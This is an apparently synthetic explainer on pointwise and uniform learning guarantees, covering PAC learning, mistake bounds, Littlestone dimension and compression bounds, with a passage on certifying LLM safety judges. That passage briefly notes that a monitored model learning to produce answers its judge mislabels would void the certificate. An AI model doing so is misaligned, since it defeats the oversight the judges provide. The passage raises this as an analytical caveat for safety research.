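# Pointwise and Uniform Guarantees in Alignment Theory

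## What separates a pointwise from a uniform guarantee?

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, borrows many of its theorems from the mathematics of learning. These theorems limit how badly a learner can do when it does not know which of many possible worlds it is in. The limits come in two main kinds. A pointwise guarantee sets a separate limit for each possible world, such as how many errors the learner makes or how long until they stop, and there may be no bound on how much these limits differ between worlds. A uniform guarantee sets the same limit for every world the theorem covers.

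Pointwise and uniform guarantees differ in the order of two phrases. "For every hypothesis there is a time after which the learner makes no mistakes" is pointwise. "There is a time after which, for every hypothesis, the learner makes no mistakes" is uniform. A proof of the pointwise statement can choose the time based on the hypothesis, while a proof of the uniform statement must fix one time that works for every hypothesis.

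The terms come from mathematical analysis, where the standard example is the sequence of powers $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ for a number $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1. The powers shrink to 0 for every $x$, but getting below 0.01 takes 7 steps if $x$ is 0.5, 44 if $x$ is 0.9 and 459 if $x$ is 0.99. Some number of steps is enough for each $x$, but no single number $N$ is enough for every $x$, because the $N$-th power of $(1/2)^{1/N}$ is exactly 1/2. The example also shows that a good rate, meaning an error that shrinks fast, does not guarantee uniformity. The powers of each $x$ shrink exponentially fast, yet after any number of steps some values of $x$ still have powers arbitrarily close to 1.

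### Hypotheses and realizability

A hypothesis is a complete candidate description of how the data or the world behaves. A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that a theorem allows to be the truth, so "every hypothesis" in the theorem means every member of that set. A setting is realizable if the theorem assumes the truth is in the class. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly looser definition, in which the class only has to contain hypotheses with arbitrarily small error.

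Such a guarantee depends heavily on realizability, the assumption that the truth belongs to the hypothesis class. Take a learner that always predicts that tomorrow's symbol will be the same as today's. It does very well if the truth is a sequence that changes once, but it is wrong every day from the second day on if the truth is 0, 1, 0, 1, .... A guarantee proved for sequences that change once doesn't apply to the alternating sequence at all. Lu (2023) calls realizability a rather strong assumption in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, because scientific theories usually turn out not to be perfectly correct. The agnostic setting instead puts no condition on the truth and compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. If that hypothesis is bad, the learner may be bad too.

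### The four levels

Suppose a learner $A$ answers a series of yes-or-no questions and receives the right answer after each. Let $h$ be the true hypothesis and $x$ be whatever else can vary, such as the order of the questions. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is".

| Level | Quantifiers | The number may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual guarantee | $\exists A\ \forall h\ \forall x\ \exists T$: no mistakes after time $T$ | the hypothesis and the data |
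| Per-hypothesis bound | $\exists A\ \forall h\ \exists m\ \forall x$: at most $m$ mistakes | the hypothesis |
| Uniform count bound | $\exists A\ \exists m\ \forall h\ \forall x$: at most $m$ mistakes | the class only |
| Uniform time bound | $\exists A\ \exists T\ \forall h\ \forall x$: no mistakes after time $T$ | the class only |

The eventual guarantee and the per-hypothesis bound are both pointwise. Each guarantee in the table implies the one above it. If all mistakes are over by time $T$, there are at most $T$ of them. A single limit $m$ for the whole class is also a limit for each hypothesis. A learner that makes finitely many mistakes eventually makes its last one, though we may not know when.

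These implications apply to guarantees that mistakes stop altogether. A guarantee that the error rate will be below 1 percent after 1,000 examples is also uniform in time, but it allows mistakes to continue forever, so it doesn't imply that their total number is finite.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, define a similar series of guarantees for a different task. Their learner sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings from that language, with no feedback. The guarantees concern how many distinct examples the learner needs before all its output is correct. In the weakest definition, this number is quantified last, after the language and the stream of examples, so it can depend on both. Moving it "left" past the stream makes it depend on the language alone, and moving it left again past the language gives one number for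 the whole class. In the notation of *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), this second move replaces $t^*(\mathcal{C}, K)$, which depends on the collection $\mathcal{C}$ and the target language $K$, with $t^*(\mathcal{C})$.

If each hypothesis is one fixed sequence and the learner sees it in order, nothing else varies, so the two pointwise levels differ little. The learner makes some number of mistakes $m(h)$ on $h$, and a per-hypothesis bound adds only an explicit formula for $m(h)$.

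### The switch on day k

Suppose there is one hypothesis for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, under which the sequence is 0 before day $k$ and 1 from then on. The learner predicts each day's symbol before seeing it. If it predicts 0 on day 1 and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw, it is wrong only on day $k$, so the number of mistakes has a uniform bound of one.

No learner can have a uniform time bound. Suppose some learner made no mistakes after day $T$, whatever $k$ is. Compare the sequence that switches on day $T+1$ with the one that switches on day $T+2$. Both are zero for the first $T$ days, so the learner makes the same prediction for day $T+1$ in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

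The argument extends to any class of binary sequences, which can have a uniform time bound only if it is finite. If a learner makes no mistakes after day $T$ on any sequence in the class, the first $T$ symbols determine the rest of the sequence, and there are only $2^T$ ways to choose those symbols. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees the labels on a growing region of inputs and has to recover the whole rule. They prove that, when the order of the regions is fixed, one stopping level works for every target if and only if the class is also finite. They also give an example similar to the switch example, in which a single input has label 1 and all others have label 0. A learner that predicts 0 until the 1 appears makes at most one mistake, but after any number of zeros, infinitely many candidates remain.

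The bound of one mistake depends on the days arriving in order. Suppose instead that an adversary may ask about any day at any time, such as whether the symbol on day 512 is a 1. If $k$ can be anything from 1 to 1,024, the adversary asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner's answer wrong. Half the candidates survive each time, so the learner makes ten mistakes. A range of $2^n$ candidates gives $n$ mistakes, so the full class has no uniform bound on the number of mistakes. In Lu's terms, the class has infinite Littlestone dimension, which the next section defines.

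When questions can come in any order, the two pointwise levels also differ. One learner answers 0 unless it has already seen a 1 on that day or an earlier one. Each mistake reveals a 1 on an earlier day than any seen so far, so the learner can make only finitely many mistakes. But if the truth is $k = 1$ and the questions run down from day 1,000 to day 1, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and starting from a later day would produce even more. This learner has an eventual guarantee but no per-hypothesis bound. Another learner answers 1 unless it has already seen a 0 on that day or a later one. Each mistake reveals a 0 on a later day than any seen so far, and there are only $k-1$ zeros, so it makes at most $k-1$ mistakes in any order.

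For some classes no learner can make that improvement. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the truth is a secret real number $y$, and each question asks whether $y$ is in some finite set. A learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, which leaves finitely many candidates, and then work through them with finitely many more mistakes. Now suppose some learner had a mistake bound $m(y)$ for each $y$. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many possible bounds, so infinitely many numbers share some bound $m_0$. An adversary can take $2^{m_0+1}$ of these numbers, repeatedly ask about half of those still consistent with the previous answers, and contradict the learner every time. The learner then makes $m_0 + 1$ mistakes, and the one remaining number is consistent with every answer, which violates its bound of $m_0$.

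### Finitely many 1s

The other small class contains every sequence with finitely many 1s, and the learner sees the terms of the true sequence in order. The learner that always predicts 0 makes one mistake for each 1, so its per-hypothesis bound is the number of 1s in the true sequence.

No learner has a uniform count bound here. Fix any deterministic learner and any number $n$. For the first $n$ days, let each symbol be the opposite of what the learner predicts, and let every later symbol be 0. The learner has made $n$ mistakes, and the sequence has at most $n$ 1s, so it is in the class. (Flipping coins gives only modest relief, since an adversary who does the same for $n$ days still causes $n/2$ mistakes on average.)

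The learner can do even worse if the adversary does not have to commit to a hypothesis. In the online game of Bousquet and colleagues, the adversary's answers only have to fit some member of the class after each round. Against the learner that always predicts 0, the adversary can therefore answer 1 in every round. After any finite number of rounds, some sequence with finitely many 1s fits the answers so far, even though the infinite sequence of 1s is not in the class. The learner makes a mistake in every round, so it loses even the guarantee that its mistakes eventually stop.

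Lu's version of the game fixes the truth from the start, which seems more natural if the adversary represents the laws of nature. Lu shows that this requirement doesn't change uniform bounds on the number of mistakes. If an uncommitted adversary could force more mistakes than the bound allows by some round, some hypothesis would fit all its answers up to that round, and an adversary committed to that hypothesis from the start could have forced the same mistakes.

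### Times, inputs and random draws

A guarantee that is uniform over hypotheses may still be pointwise over something else.

A guarantee can be pointwise or uniform over time. Suppose a theorem guarantees that on each day the learner's error is small with probability 99 percent. If the errors are independent across days, the chance that the error is small on all of the first 100 days is only about 37 percent. A uniform guarantee, which covers all days together, is stronger than a pointwise one, which covers each day separately, and it usually needs its own proof.

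Similarly, a learner can be right on every input or right on average, and an average error of 1 percent is compatible with being wrong every time on the same 1 percent of inputs. The order of the evidence matters too. Yang and colleagues show that if the domain is infinite and the class has more than two hypotheses, no amount of evidence identifies the truth under every order of presentation. Among any three different rules with yes-or-no labels, at least two agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can show those inputs first for as long as it likes, and they won't distinguish the two rules.

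When data or learners are random, guarantees come in at least three strengths that are easily confused. A bound in expectation limits the average over all draws. A bound with high probability allows a stated chance of failure. An almost sure statement holds with probability 1, but the time it refers to may depend on the draw. Tossing a fair coin until it lands heads takes 2 tosses on average, at most 10 with probability above 99.9 percent, and a finite number almost surely, but no fixed number of tosses is enough for every run. An almost sure guarantee with no stated time is therefore only an eventual guarantee.

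The probability distribution that generates the data can vary as well. Bousquet and colleagues call a class learnable at rate $R$ if some learner has, for every realizable distribution $P$, constants $C$ and $c$ such that its expected error after $n$ examples is at most $C \cdot R(cn)$. The constants may depend on $P$, just as the speed at which the powers of $x$ shrink depends on $x$. Every learning curve can therefore fall exponentially while the worst case over all distributions falls no faster than $1/n$, or does not fall at all. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) gives an extreme example, a countable class on which no deterministic learner has a better worst-case guarantee, at any sample size, than always answering 1/2. A suitable learner still improves at a nearly exponential rate on each distribution separately.

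A practical way to classify a theorem is by what the number in its guarantee depends on. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sorts three standard notions of learning this way. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, discussed in the next section, the required sample size depends only on the chosen accuracy and confidence. In nonuniform learning it also depends on the hypothesis the learner has to match, and in universal consistency it depends on the unknown distribution as well.

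### Computable bounds

A bound can exist even if no one can find its value. It is computable if some program takes a description of what the bound depends on and outputs a valid limit.

Yang and colleagues report both cases for rules that classify strings. For finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, the labels of all strings up to length $2q-2$ are enough to single out any rule that needs at most $q$ states. With ten states, that length is 18. For linear context-free grammars, which can describe more rules, a sufficient length exists for each size of grammar, but no program can compute an upper limit on it from the size. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether two grammars describe the same language, by comparing them on all strings up to that limit, and no program can decide that in general.

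To use a computable bound, the user must also know the values it depends on. In the switch example, the date of the mistake is easy to compute from $k$, but the user does not know $k$. Sterkenburg discusses "oracle bounds", which have the same problem because their error term depends on where in the class the best hypothesis lies. The same learning method also has a bound that depends on which part of the class the learner picked its hypothesis from. The user can compute this bound only after training, so its practical value is somewhere between that of a uniform bound and an oracle bound.

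### Why the difference matters for safety

A person who relies on a system needs a number before knowing which hypothesis is true. Suppose an engineer checks every output of an AI system and wants to know when the checking can stop. With a uniform time bound of 90 days, the engineer knows on the first day. A uniform count bound of one mistake tells the engineer how much damage to plan for, provided the damage can be undone, but if the mistake can happen on any day, as in the switch example, the checking always remains necessary. A per-hypothesis bound gives a number only to someone who already knows which hypothesis is true, and an eventual guarantee may give no number even then. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in a textbook passage that Sterkenburg quotes, make the same complaint about sample sizes, that outside PAC learning "we do not know in advance how many" examples the learner will need.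 An engineer with only a pointwise guarantee has the same problem, even after 90 days without trouble, because there may still be infinitely many open hypotheses under which the trouble starts on day 91 or later.

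## What do PAC learning and mistake bounds promise?

PAC learning and mistake bounds each give one number that holds for a whole hypothesis class. In PAC learning, the number is how many examples the learner needs to see before its error rate is probably low. In the mistake-bound model, it is a limit on how many errors the learner will ever make. PAC learning assumes random examples from a fixed distribution, while a mistake bound holds even if an adversary picks every example.

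### One sample size for every target

In PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives a batch of labeled examples and then outputs a rule. An unknown probability distribution $D$ generates each input independently, and the labels come from the true hypothesis $h$, also called the target. The rule's error is the probability that it disagrees with $h$ on a new input from $D$.

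The user chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: the largest acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and the acceptable chance of failure $\delta$. Gavaldá, López-Valdés and colleagues (2010), in *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory*, list what the learner must cope with, which is every target in the class, every distribution and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Leaving computing time aside, a class is PAC learnable if

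$$\exists A\ \exists m\ \forall \varepsilon,\delta\ \forall h\ \forall D:\quad \Pr\big[\mathrm{error}_D(A(S)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples, and $A(S)$ is the rule that the learner $A$ outputs after seeing $S$. "Probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately correct" to $\varepsilon$. Because $m$ is quantified before $h$ and $D$, the same sample size works for every target and every distribution, so this is a uniform time bound on the error rate.

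For a finite class $H$, a short calculation gives a sample size. Let the learner output any hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples. At least one does, because the truth is in the class. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis agrees with the truth on one random input with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one bad hypothesis fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound. That sum is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and it is no larger than $\delta$ if

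$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Suppose the class has $2^{100}$ hypotheses, one for each string of 100 bits, and the user wants an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001. Then $\ln|H|$ is 69.3 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 6.9, so 7,623 examples are enough. This number is small for a class of about $10^{30}$ hypotheses because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. One more bit of description doubles the class and requires about 70 more examples.

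Most of those examples are needed because the learner chooses its rule after seeing the data. If someone instead chooses one rule in advance and wants a test that a bad rule would pass with probability at most 0.001, $\ln|H|$ is zero and 691 examples without an error are enough. The learner needs the other 6,900 or so because, among $10^{30}$ candidates, a bad one could easily fit a small sample by luck.

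The calculation assumes realizability. Without it, there may be no hypothesis that fits the sample, and theorists usually ask for uniform convergence instead. This means that, with high probability, every hypothesis in the class has an error rate on the sample close to its true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, shows that $\ln(2|H|/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples are enough for uniform convergence to within $\varepsilon$. With the same numbers as before, this is about 385,000 examples. The user can then trust the measured error rate of whichever hypothesis the learner picks to within one percentage point, although that error rate may be high.

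Even with enough examples, learning may take too long to be feasible. Valiant's definition also limits the learner's running time, which may grow with the size of the target's description. With 30 features, a few thousand examples determine a rule of the form "all of these features, or all of those" well enough. But Gavaldá and colleagues list this class of rules among those for which no efficient learner can always output a rule of the same form, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

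### Infinite classes

If the class is infinite, $\ln|H|$ is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces $\ln|H|$ as the measure of the class's size. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses produce every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

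Thresholds on the real line are the standard example. For each real number $a$, one hypothesis labels $x$ with 1 if $x \ge a$ and 0 otherwise. The class shatters any single point, since the threshold can lie on either side of it. It doesn't shatter any pair of points, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. So its VC dimension is 1, although it has uncountably many members.

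The central theorem of PAC learning is that, apart from some technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, cite VC dimension as a leading example of a single number that captures a notion of learnability. A sample size of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(d\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})$ is enough to learn a class with VC dimension $d$.

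The sufficiency of finite VC dimension for PAC learning is proved by counting labelings. When $m$ is at least $d$, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ inputs in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways, far fewer than $2^m$ when $m$ is large. A union bound over these labelings then replaces the union bound over hypotheses used for a finite class.

Conversely, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any $m$ the class shatters some set of $2m$ inputs. Let $D$ be uniform on that set. After $m$ examples the learner has seen at most half of the set, and the labels on the rest could still be anything. If the labels are chosen by fair coin tosses, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 for some target in the class, so no sample size $m$ is enough for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

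Thresholds allow a more direct argument. The learner puts its threshold at the smallest input in the sample that has label 1, so it errs only between the true threshold and that input. If this gap has probability above $\varepsilon$, then no example fell in the slice of probability $\varepsilon$ just above the true threshold, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With the numbers used above, 691 examples are again enough.

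### The error is an average

The PAC guarantee holds for every distribution, but it bounds the error only under the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the learner settles on 0.505. Its error is half a percent. If people then use the rule only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.505, it is wrong every time. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because those inputs come from a different distribution.

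So the guarantee is uniform over hypotheses and distributions, but not over inputs. A later section covers how much harm rare inputs can do. The failure probability $\delta$ accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, which the user usually cannot detect.

### Counting mistakes without a distribution

Nick Littlestone proposed the mistake-bound model in 1988. It uses the question-and-answer setting of the previous section, with no separate training phase. Hitchcock's *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* defines a learner's mistake bound as the largest number of wrong predictions it makes over any choice of target and any sequence of examples. This is a uniform count bound, and it needs no assumption about probabilities.

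The halving algorithm gives such a bound for every finite class. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all answers so far and predicts what the majority of them predict. When the learner is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses on the list are wrong too, and it deletes them. After $M$ mistakes, at most $|H|/2^M$ hypotheses remain. The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so $|H|/2^M$ is at least 1 and $M$ is at most $\log_2|H|$. For the class of $2^{100}$ hypotheses, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, no matter who chooses the questions.

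No computer can take a vote among $2^{100}$ hypotheses, but some classes have learners that need less computation and have somewhat weaker bounds. Hitchcock describes Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which learns rules of the form "at least one of these features is present". Each feature starts with weight 1, and the learner predicts yes if the total weight of the features present exceeds half the total number of features. After a wrong "no" it doubles the weights of the features present, and after a wrong "yes" it sets them to zero. If at most $k$ of $n$ features matter, it makes at most $2k\log_2 n + 2$ mistakes. With 5 relevant features out of 1,024, that is at most 102 mistakes. The halving algorithm would make at most 43, but it would have to track more than nine trillion rules.

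A mistake bound also yields a PAC guarantee. If a learner changes its rule only after a mistake, we can give it random examples and stop once its current rule has been right enough times in a row. With at most 100 mistakes, the learner tries at most 101 rules, and 1,153 correct predictions in a row are enough to accept one at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The procedure takes at most about 116,000 examples. That is far more than 7,623, but the procedure works for any class with a mistake bound of 100, including infinite ones.

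### The exact optimum

The bound of $\log_2|H|$ is often too high. The best possible bound is the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of questions an adversary can ask while always being free to give either answer and remain consistent with some hypothesis in $H$. For example, $H$ could contain the four sequences that switch from 0 to 1 on day $k$, with $k$ from 1 to 4. The adversary first asks about day 2, then chooses its next question based on the answer it gave.

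| Answer for day 2 | Next question | Answer | Hypothesis that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 1 | 1 | $k = 1$ |
| 1 | day 1 | 0 | $k = 2$ |
| 0 | day 3 | 1 | $k = 3$ |
| 0 | day 3 | 0 | $k = 4$ |

These questions form a tree of depth 2, and each path through it has a hypothesis that fits it. When this holds, the class is said to shatter the tree. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters. A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths, and each path needs a different hypothesis, so the dimension is at most $\log_2|H|$. The four hypotheses in this example therefore can't shatter a tree of depth 3, so the dimension is exactly 2.

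An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the hypothesis class. The adversary starts at the top of a shattered tree of depth $d$, declares each prediction wrong and follows the branch for the opposite label. After $d$ mistakes, some hypothesis in the class still fits all the labels.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes. For each question, it splits the remaining hypotheses into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, computes the Littlestone dimension of each group, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because placing the question above their two trees would then make a tree of depth $d+1$. So whenever the learner is wrong, the remaining hypotheses have a smaller dimension than before. After $d$ mistakes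 the dimension is 0, so all remaining hypotheses give the same answer to every question.

Few results in learning theory are this exact, as Filmus and colleagues point out, but this one applies only to deterministic learners and realizable data. They extend it to randomized learners and to data that no hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. A randomized learner can make fewer mistakes in expectation, though never fewer than $d/2$. If the best hypothesis in the class makes $k$ mistakes, a randomized learner can keep its expected number below $k$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{kd} + d$. With a wrong hypothesis class, the learner may therefore make about as many mistakes as the best hypothesis does, and that number may keep growing forever.

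Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. As in the switch example, the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range, and on the real line it never runs out of midpoints. The class therefore shatters trees of every depth, and no learner has a uniform bound on its number of mistakes. The dimension is infinite only because the inputs can be arbitrarily close together. With 64-bit inputs, the dimension is 64. The next section covers what a learner can still achieve on classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

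PAC learning works for thresholds on the real line because random examples don't depend on the learner's predictions. Suppose the learner that uses the smallest positive example so far as its threshold must also predict each random example's label before seeing it. It errs on example $t$ only if that example is the smallest positive one so far, which has probability at most $1/t$. The expected number of mistakes in the first million examples is therefore at most $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/1{,}000{,}000$, or about 14. The error rate falls quickly, but the total number of mistakes can still grow without limit.

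### The bound has no dates

A limit of 100 mistakes does not restrict when they happen. An adversary can ask the halving algorithm a billion questions on which all $2^{100}$ hypotheses agree. The algorithm answers every one correctly, eliminates no hypotheses, and can still make all 100 mistakes afterwards. A long run of correct answers is therefore reassuring only if the questions could have exposed a mistake.

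Let $M$ be the best expected number of mistakes that a randomized learner can guarantee. Filmus and colleagues show that an adversary can force at least $M - 0.001$ mistakes in expectation within about $2M + 10$ questions. But the mistakes can also come much later, whether the questions come from an adversary or from nature.

After any series of answers, the Littlestone dimension of the remaining hypotheses is an exact limit on the mistakes still to come, and when the dimension reaches 0 the learner will make no more. In principle the learner can keep track of this number. A person could do so by hand for a class as small as the four switch days, but nobody can for a class as rich as the functions a neural network can compute.

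### From classical bounds to neural networks

The bounds above guarantee almost nothing when applied directly to modern neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the finite-class formula requires more than a trillion independent labeled examples to guarantee an error of at most 1 percent. Using the VC dimension doesn't help much, because for neural networks it also grows with the number of parameters. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it adds nothing to what they already knew, such as a bound of 100 percent on the error rate.

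*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that even choosing a prompt for a fixed model can lead to a vacuous bound. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of $50{,}000^{20}$ candidates. With 100 examples and 95 percent confidence, the union bound adds a margin of more than 1 to the measured error rate.

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the problem with uniform convergence bounds is more fundamental than crude counting. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and it did well on new points. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got nearly all of these points wrong, even though the new set was just as likely a sample as the original. So for a typical sample, there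 is a network that has small true error but gets nearly all of that sample wrong, and training on another sample could well have produced it. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every network it covers, so here it must allow a gap of nearly 100 percent between sample error and true error, even if it covers only the networks that training tends to find.

### Compression bounds

The bounds that do give useful numbers for large networks come from PAC-Bayes theory, which starts from a prior distribution over hypotheses. In the compression version, each hypothesis $h$ has a code of $L(h)$ bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The union bound then gives $h$ a share $2^{-L(h)}\delta$ of the failure probability instead of an equal share. These shares sum to at most $\delta$. For an error between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, the result is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

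$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } h,$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error on the training data and $R(h)$ is the expected error on new data. The bound holds for every distribution and doesn't assume realizability. Its width depends on which hypothesis the learner picked, and a short description makes it narrow, even if the network itself is huge.

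Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to safety monitoring in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Their judges are language models of up to 8 billion parameters that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They freeze an existing judge and adapt it with a few trained numbers. The most compressed adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits: 2 for each of 32 layers and 16 for a common scale. The frozen judge adds nothing to $L(h)$ if its makers did not use the certification examples. With 792 examples and 95 percent confidence, the formula above gives a margin of roughly 0.2.

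LoRA, the usual way to adapt such models, trains many more parameters. Describing a judge trained this way takes at least 800,000 bits, and even with 300,567 examples from the BeaverTails benchmark the margin is 0.96, so the bound is vacuous. The LoRA judges are still more accurate than the compressed ones, whose error rates on BeaverTails test data are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) get similar results for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to solve tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a large adaptation by trial and error, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny one kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy. The bound doesn't depend on how the learner found its hypothesis, so only the tiny adaptation counts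 toward $L(h)$. The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the original model's and within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. This required 439,000 to 2.5 million training tasks in each field.

Bounds for the pretraining of language models are looser, and they certify something further from what a user cares about. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the loss in predicting the next token. In a typical case with about 20 training tokens per parameter, they estimate that the bound is 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2. A loss of $x$ nats is equivalent to guessing among $e^x$ equally likely tokens, so the training loss corresponds to guessing among about 7 tokens, the bound to about 45, and blind guessing to 50,000. The bound applies only to the expected loss if each token in the training text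 were drawn again after the same preceding text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how well a model does on whole new sequences, or how good the text it writes is.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) shortens the description by coding a training process instead of the final parameters. A student model proposes training samples from its own distribution, a stronger teacher picks among them, and the code records only the picks. These take few bits when the student and the teacher nearly agree. The code takes about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 bits for the best earlier bounds. At 20 tokens per parameter, that cuts the largest part of the margin from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. The bound also gets tighter as models grow, at least over the sizes tested. However, it covers only the student, so anyone who wants a certificate for the teacher has to accept the student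 instead.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses. Its results show that a "non-vacuous" bound can be only slightly better than guessing. With a smaller calibration sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 20.11 bits, worse than guessing.

| Bound | Quantity | Measured | Certified limit | Guessing |
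|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, BeaverTails (300,567 examples) | error rate | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.5 |
| Lamb and colleagues, Egida (792 examples) | error rate | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.5 |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical case | nats per token | about 2 | about 3.8 | about 11 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, GPT-2 Small | bits per token | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
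| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Gemma-2B | bits per token | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

For someone who only wants to bound a finished model's error, a fresh test set gives a tighter bound. The model is a single hypothesis fixed before the test examples are drawn, so $L(h)$ drops out of the formula. With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.012, however large the model is. Lamb and colleagues object that labeled safety data are scarce and that a test score doesn't explain why a model generalizes. These are good reasons to study compression bounds, but a test set seems better for certifying one judge if enough labeled data are available.

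Both methods certify an average over an unchanging source of data. For the judges, that source includes the prompts, the model that answers them, its system prompt and its sampling settings, and a change to any of these can void the certificate. Zhu and colleagues' method also needs new labeled examples when the tasks change. If a monitored model learned to write answers that its judge mislabels, it would be a new source of data, and the old certificate would no longer apply.

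## What can be learned when no uniform bound exists?

PAC learning needs a finite VC dimension, and a uniform mistake bound needs a finite Littlestone dimension. Many natural classes have neither, such as the class of all polynomials or of all computer programs. A learner can still have a guarantee on such a class if the required sample size or the mistake bound can depend on the hypothesis.

### Sample sizes that depend on the target

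Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai introduced nonuniform learning in 1988. Their only change to the definition of PAC learning was to let the sample size $m(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ depend on the target $h$, though it still has to work for every distribution. Bousquet and colleagues report that Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if it is a countable union $H_1 \cup H_2 \cup H_3 \cup \dots$ of classes with finite VC dimension. For example, the class of all polynomial curves has infinite VC dimension, but it is learnable in this sense because it is the union of the classes of curves of degree at most $n$, each of which has finite VC dimension.

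Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, can learn every such union. It uses a weighted union bound. The user orders the classes so that each contains the one before it, and gives class $H_n$ a weight $w(n)$, where the weights never increase and sum to at most 1. If the acceptable failure probability is $\delta$, the bound for $H_n$ may fail with probability at most $w(n)\delta$, so the total stays at or below $\delta$.

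For finite classes in a realizable setting, the calculation from the previous section carries over. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no hypothesis in any $H_n$ fits all $m$ examples if its error is above

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln|H_n| + \ln\frac{1}{w(n)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The learner outputs a hypothesis that fits the sample, taken from the first class that contains one. If the true hypothesis is in $H_k$, the learner never searches past $H_k$, so its error is at most the bound for $H_k$. The weight $w(k)$ has the same effect on this bound as making the class $1/w(k)$ times larger.

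Suppose $H_n$ contains $2^n$ rules, and the user again wants an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001. The table shows how many examples are enough under two weightings, and how many would be enough if the user knew the right class in advance.

| First class containing the truth | Class known in advance | $w(n) = 2^{-n}$ | $w(n) = 1/(n(n+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_3$ | 899 | 1,107 | 1,148 |
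| $H_{10}$ | 1,384 | 2,078 | 1,854 |
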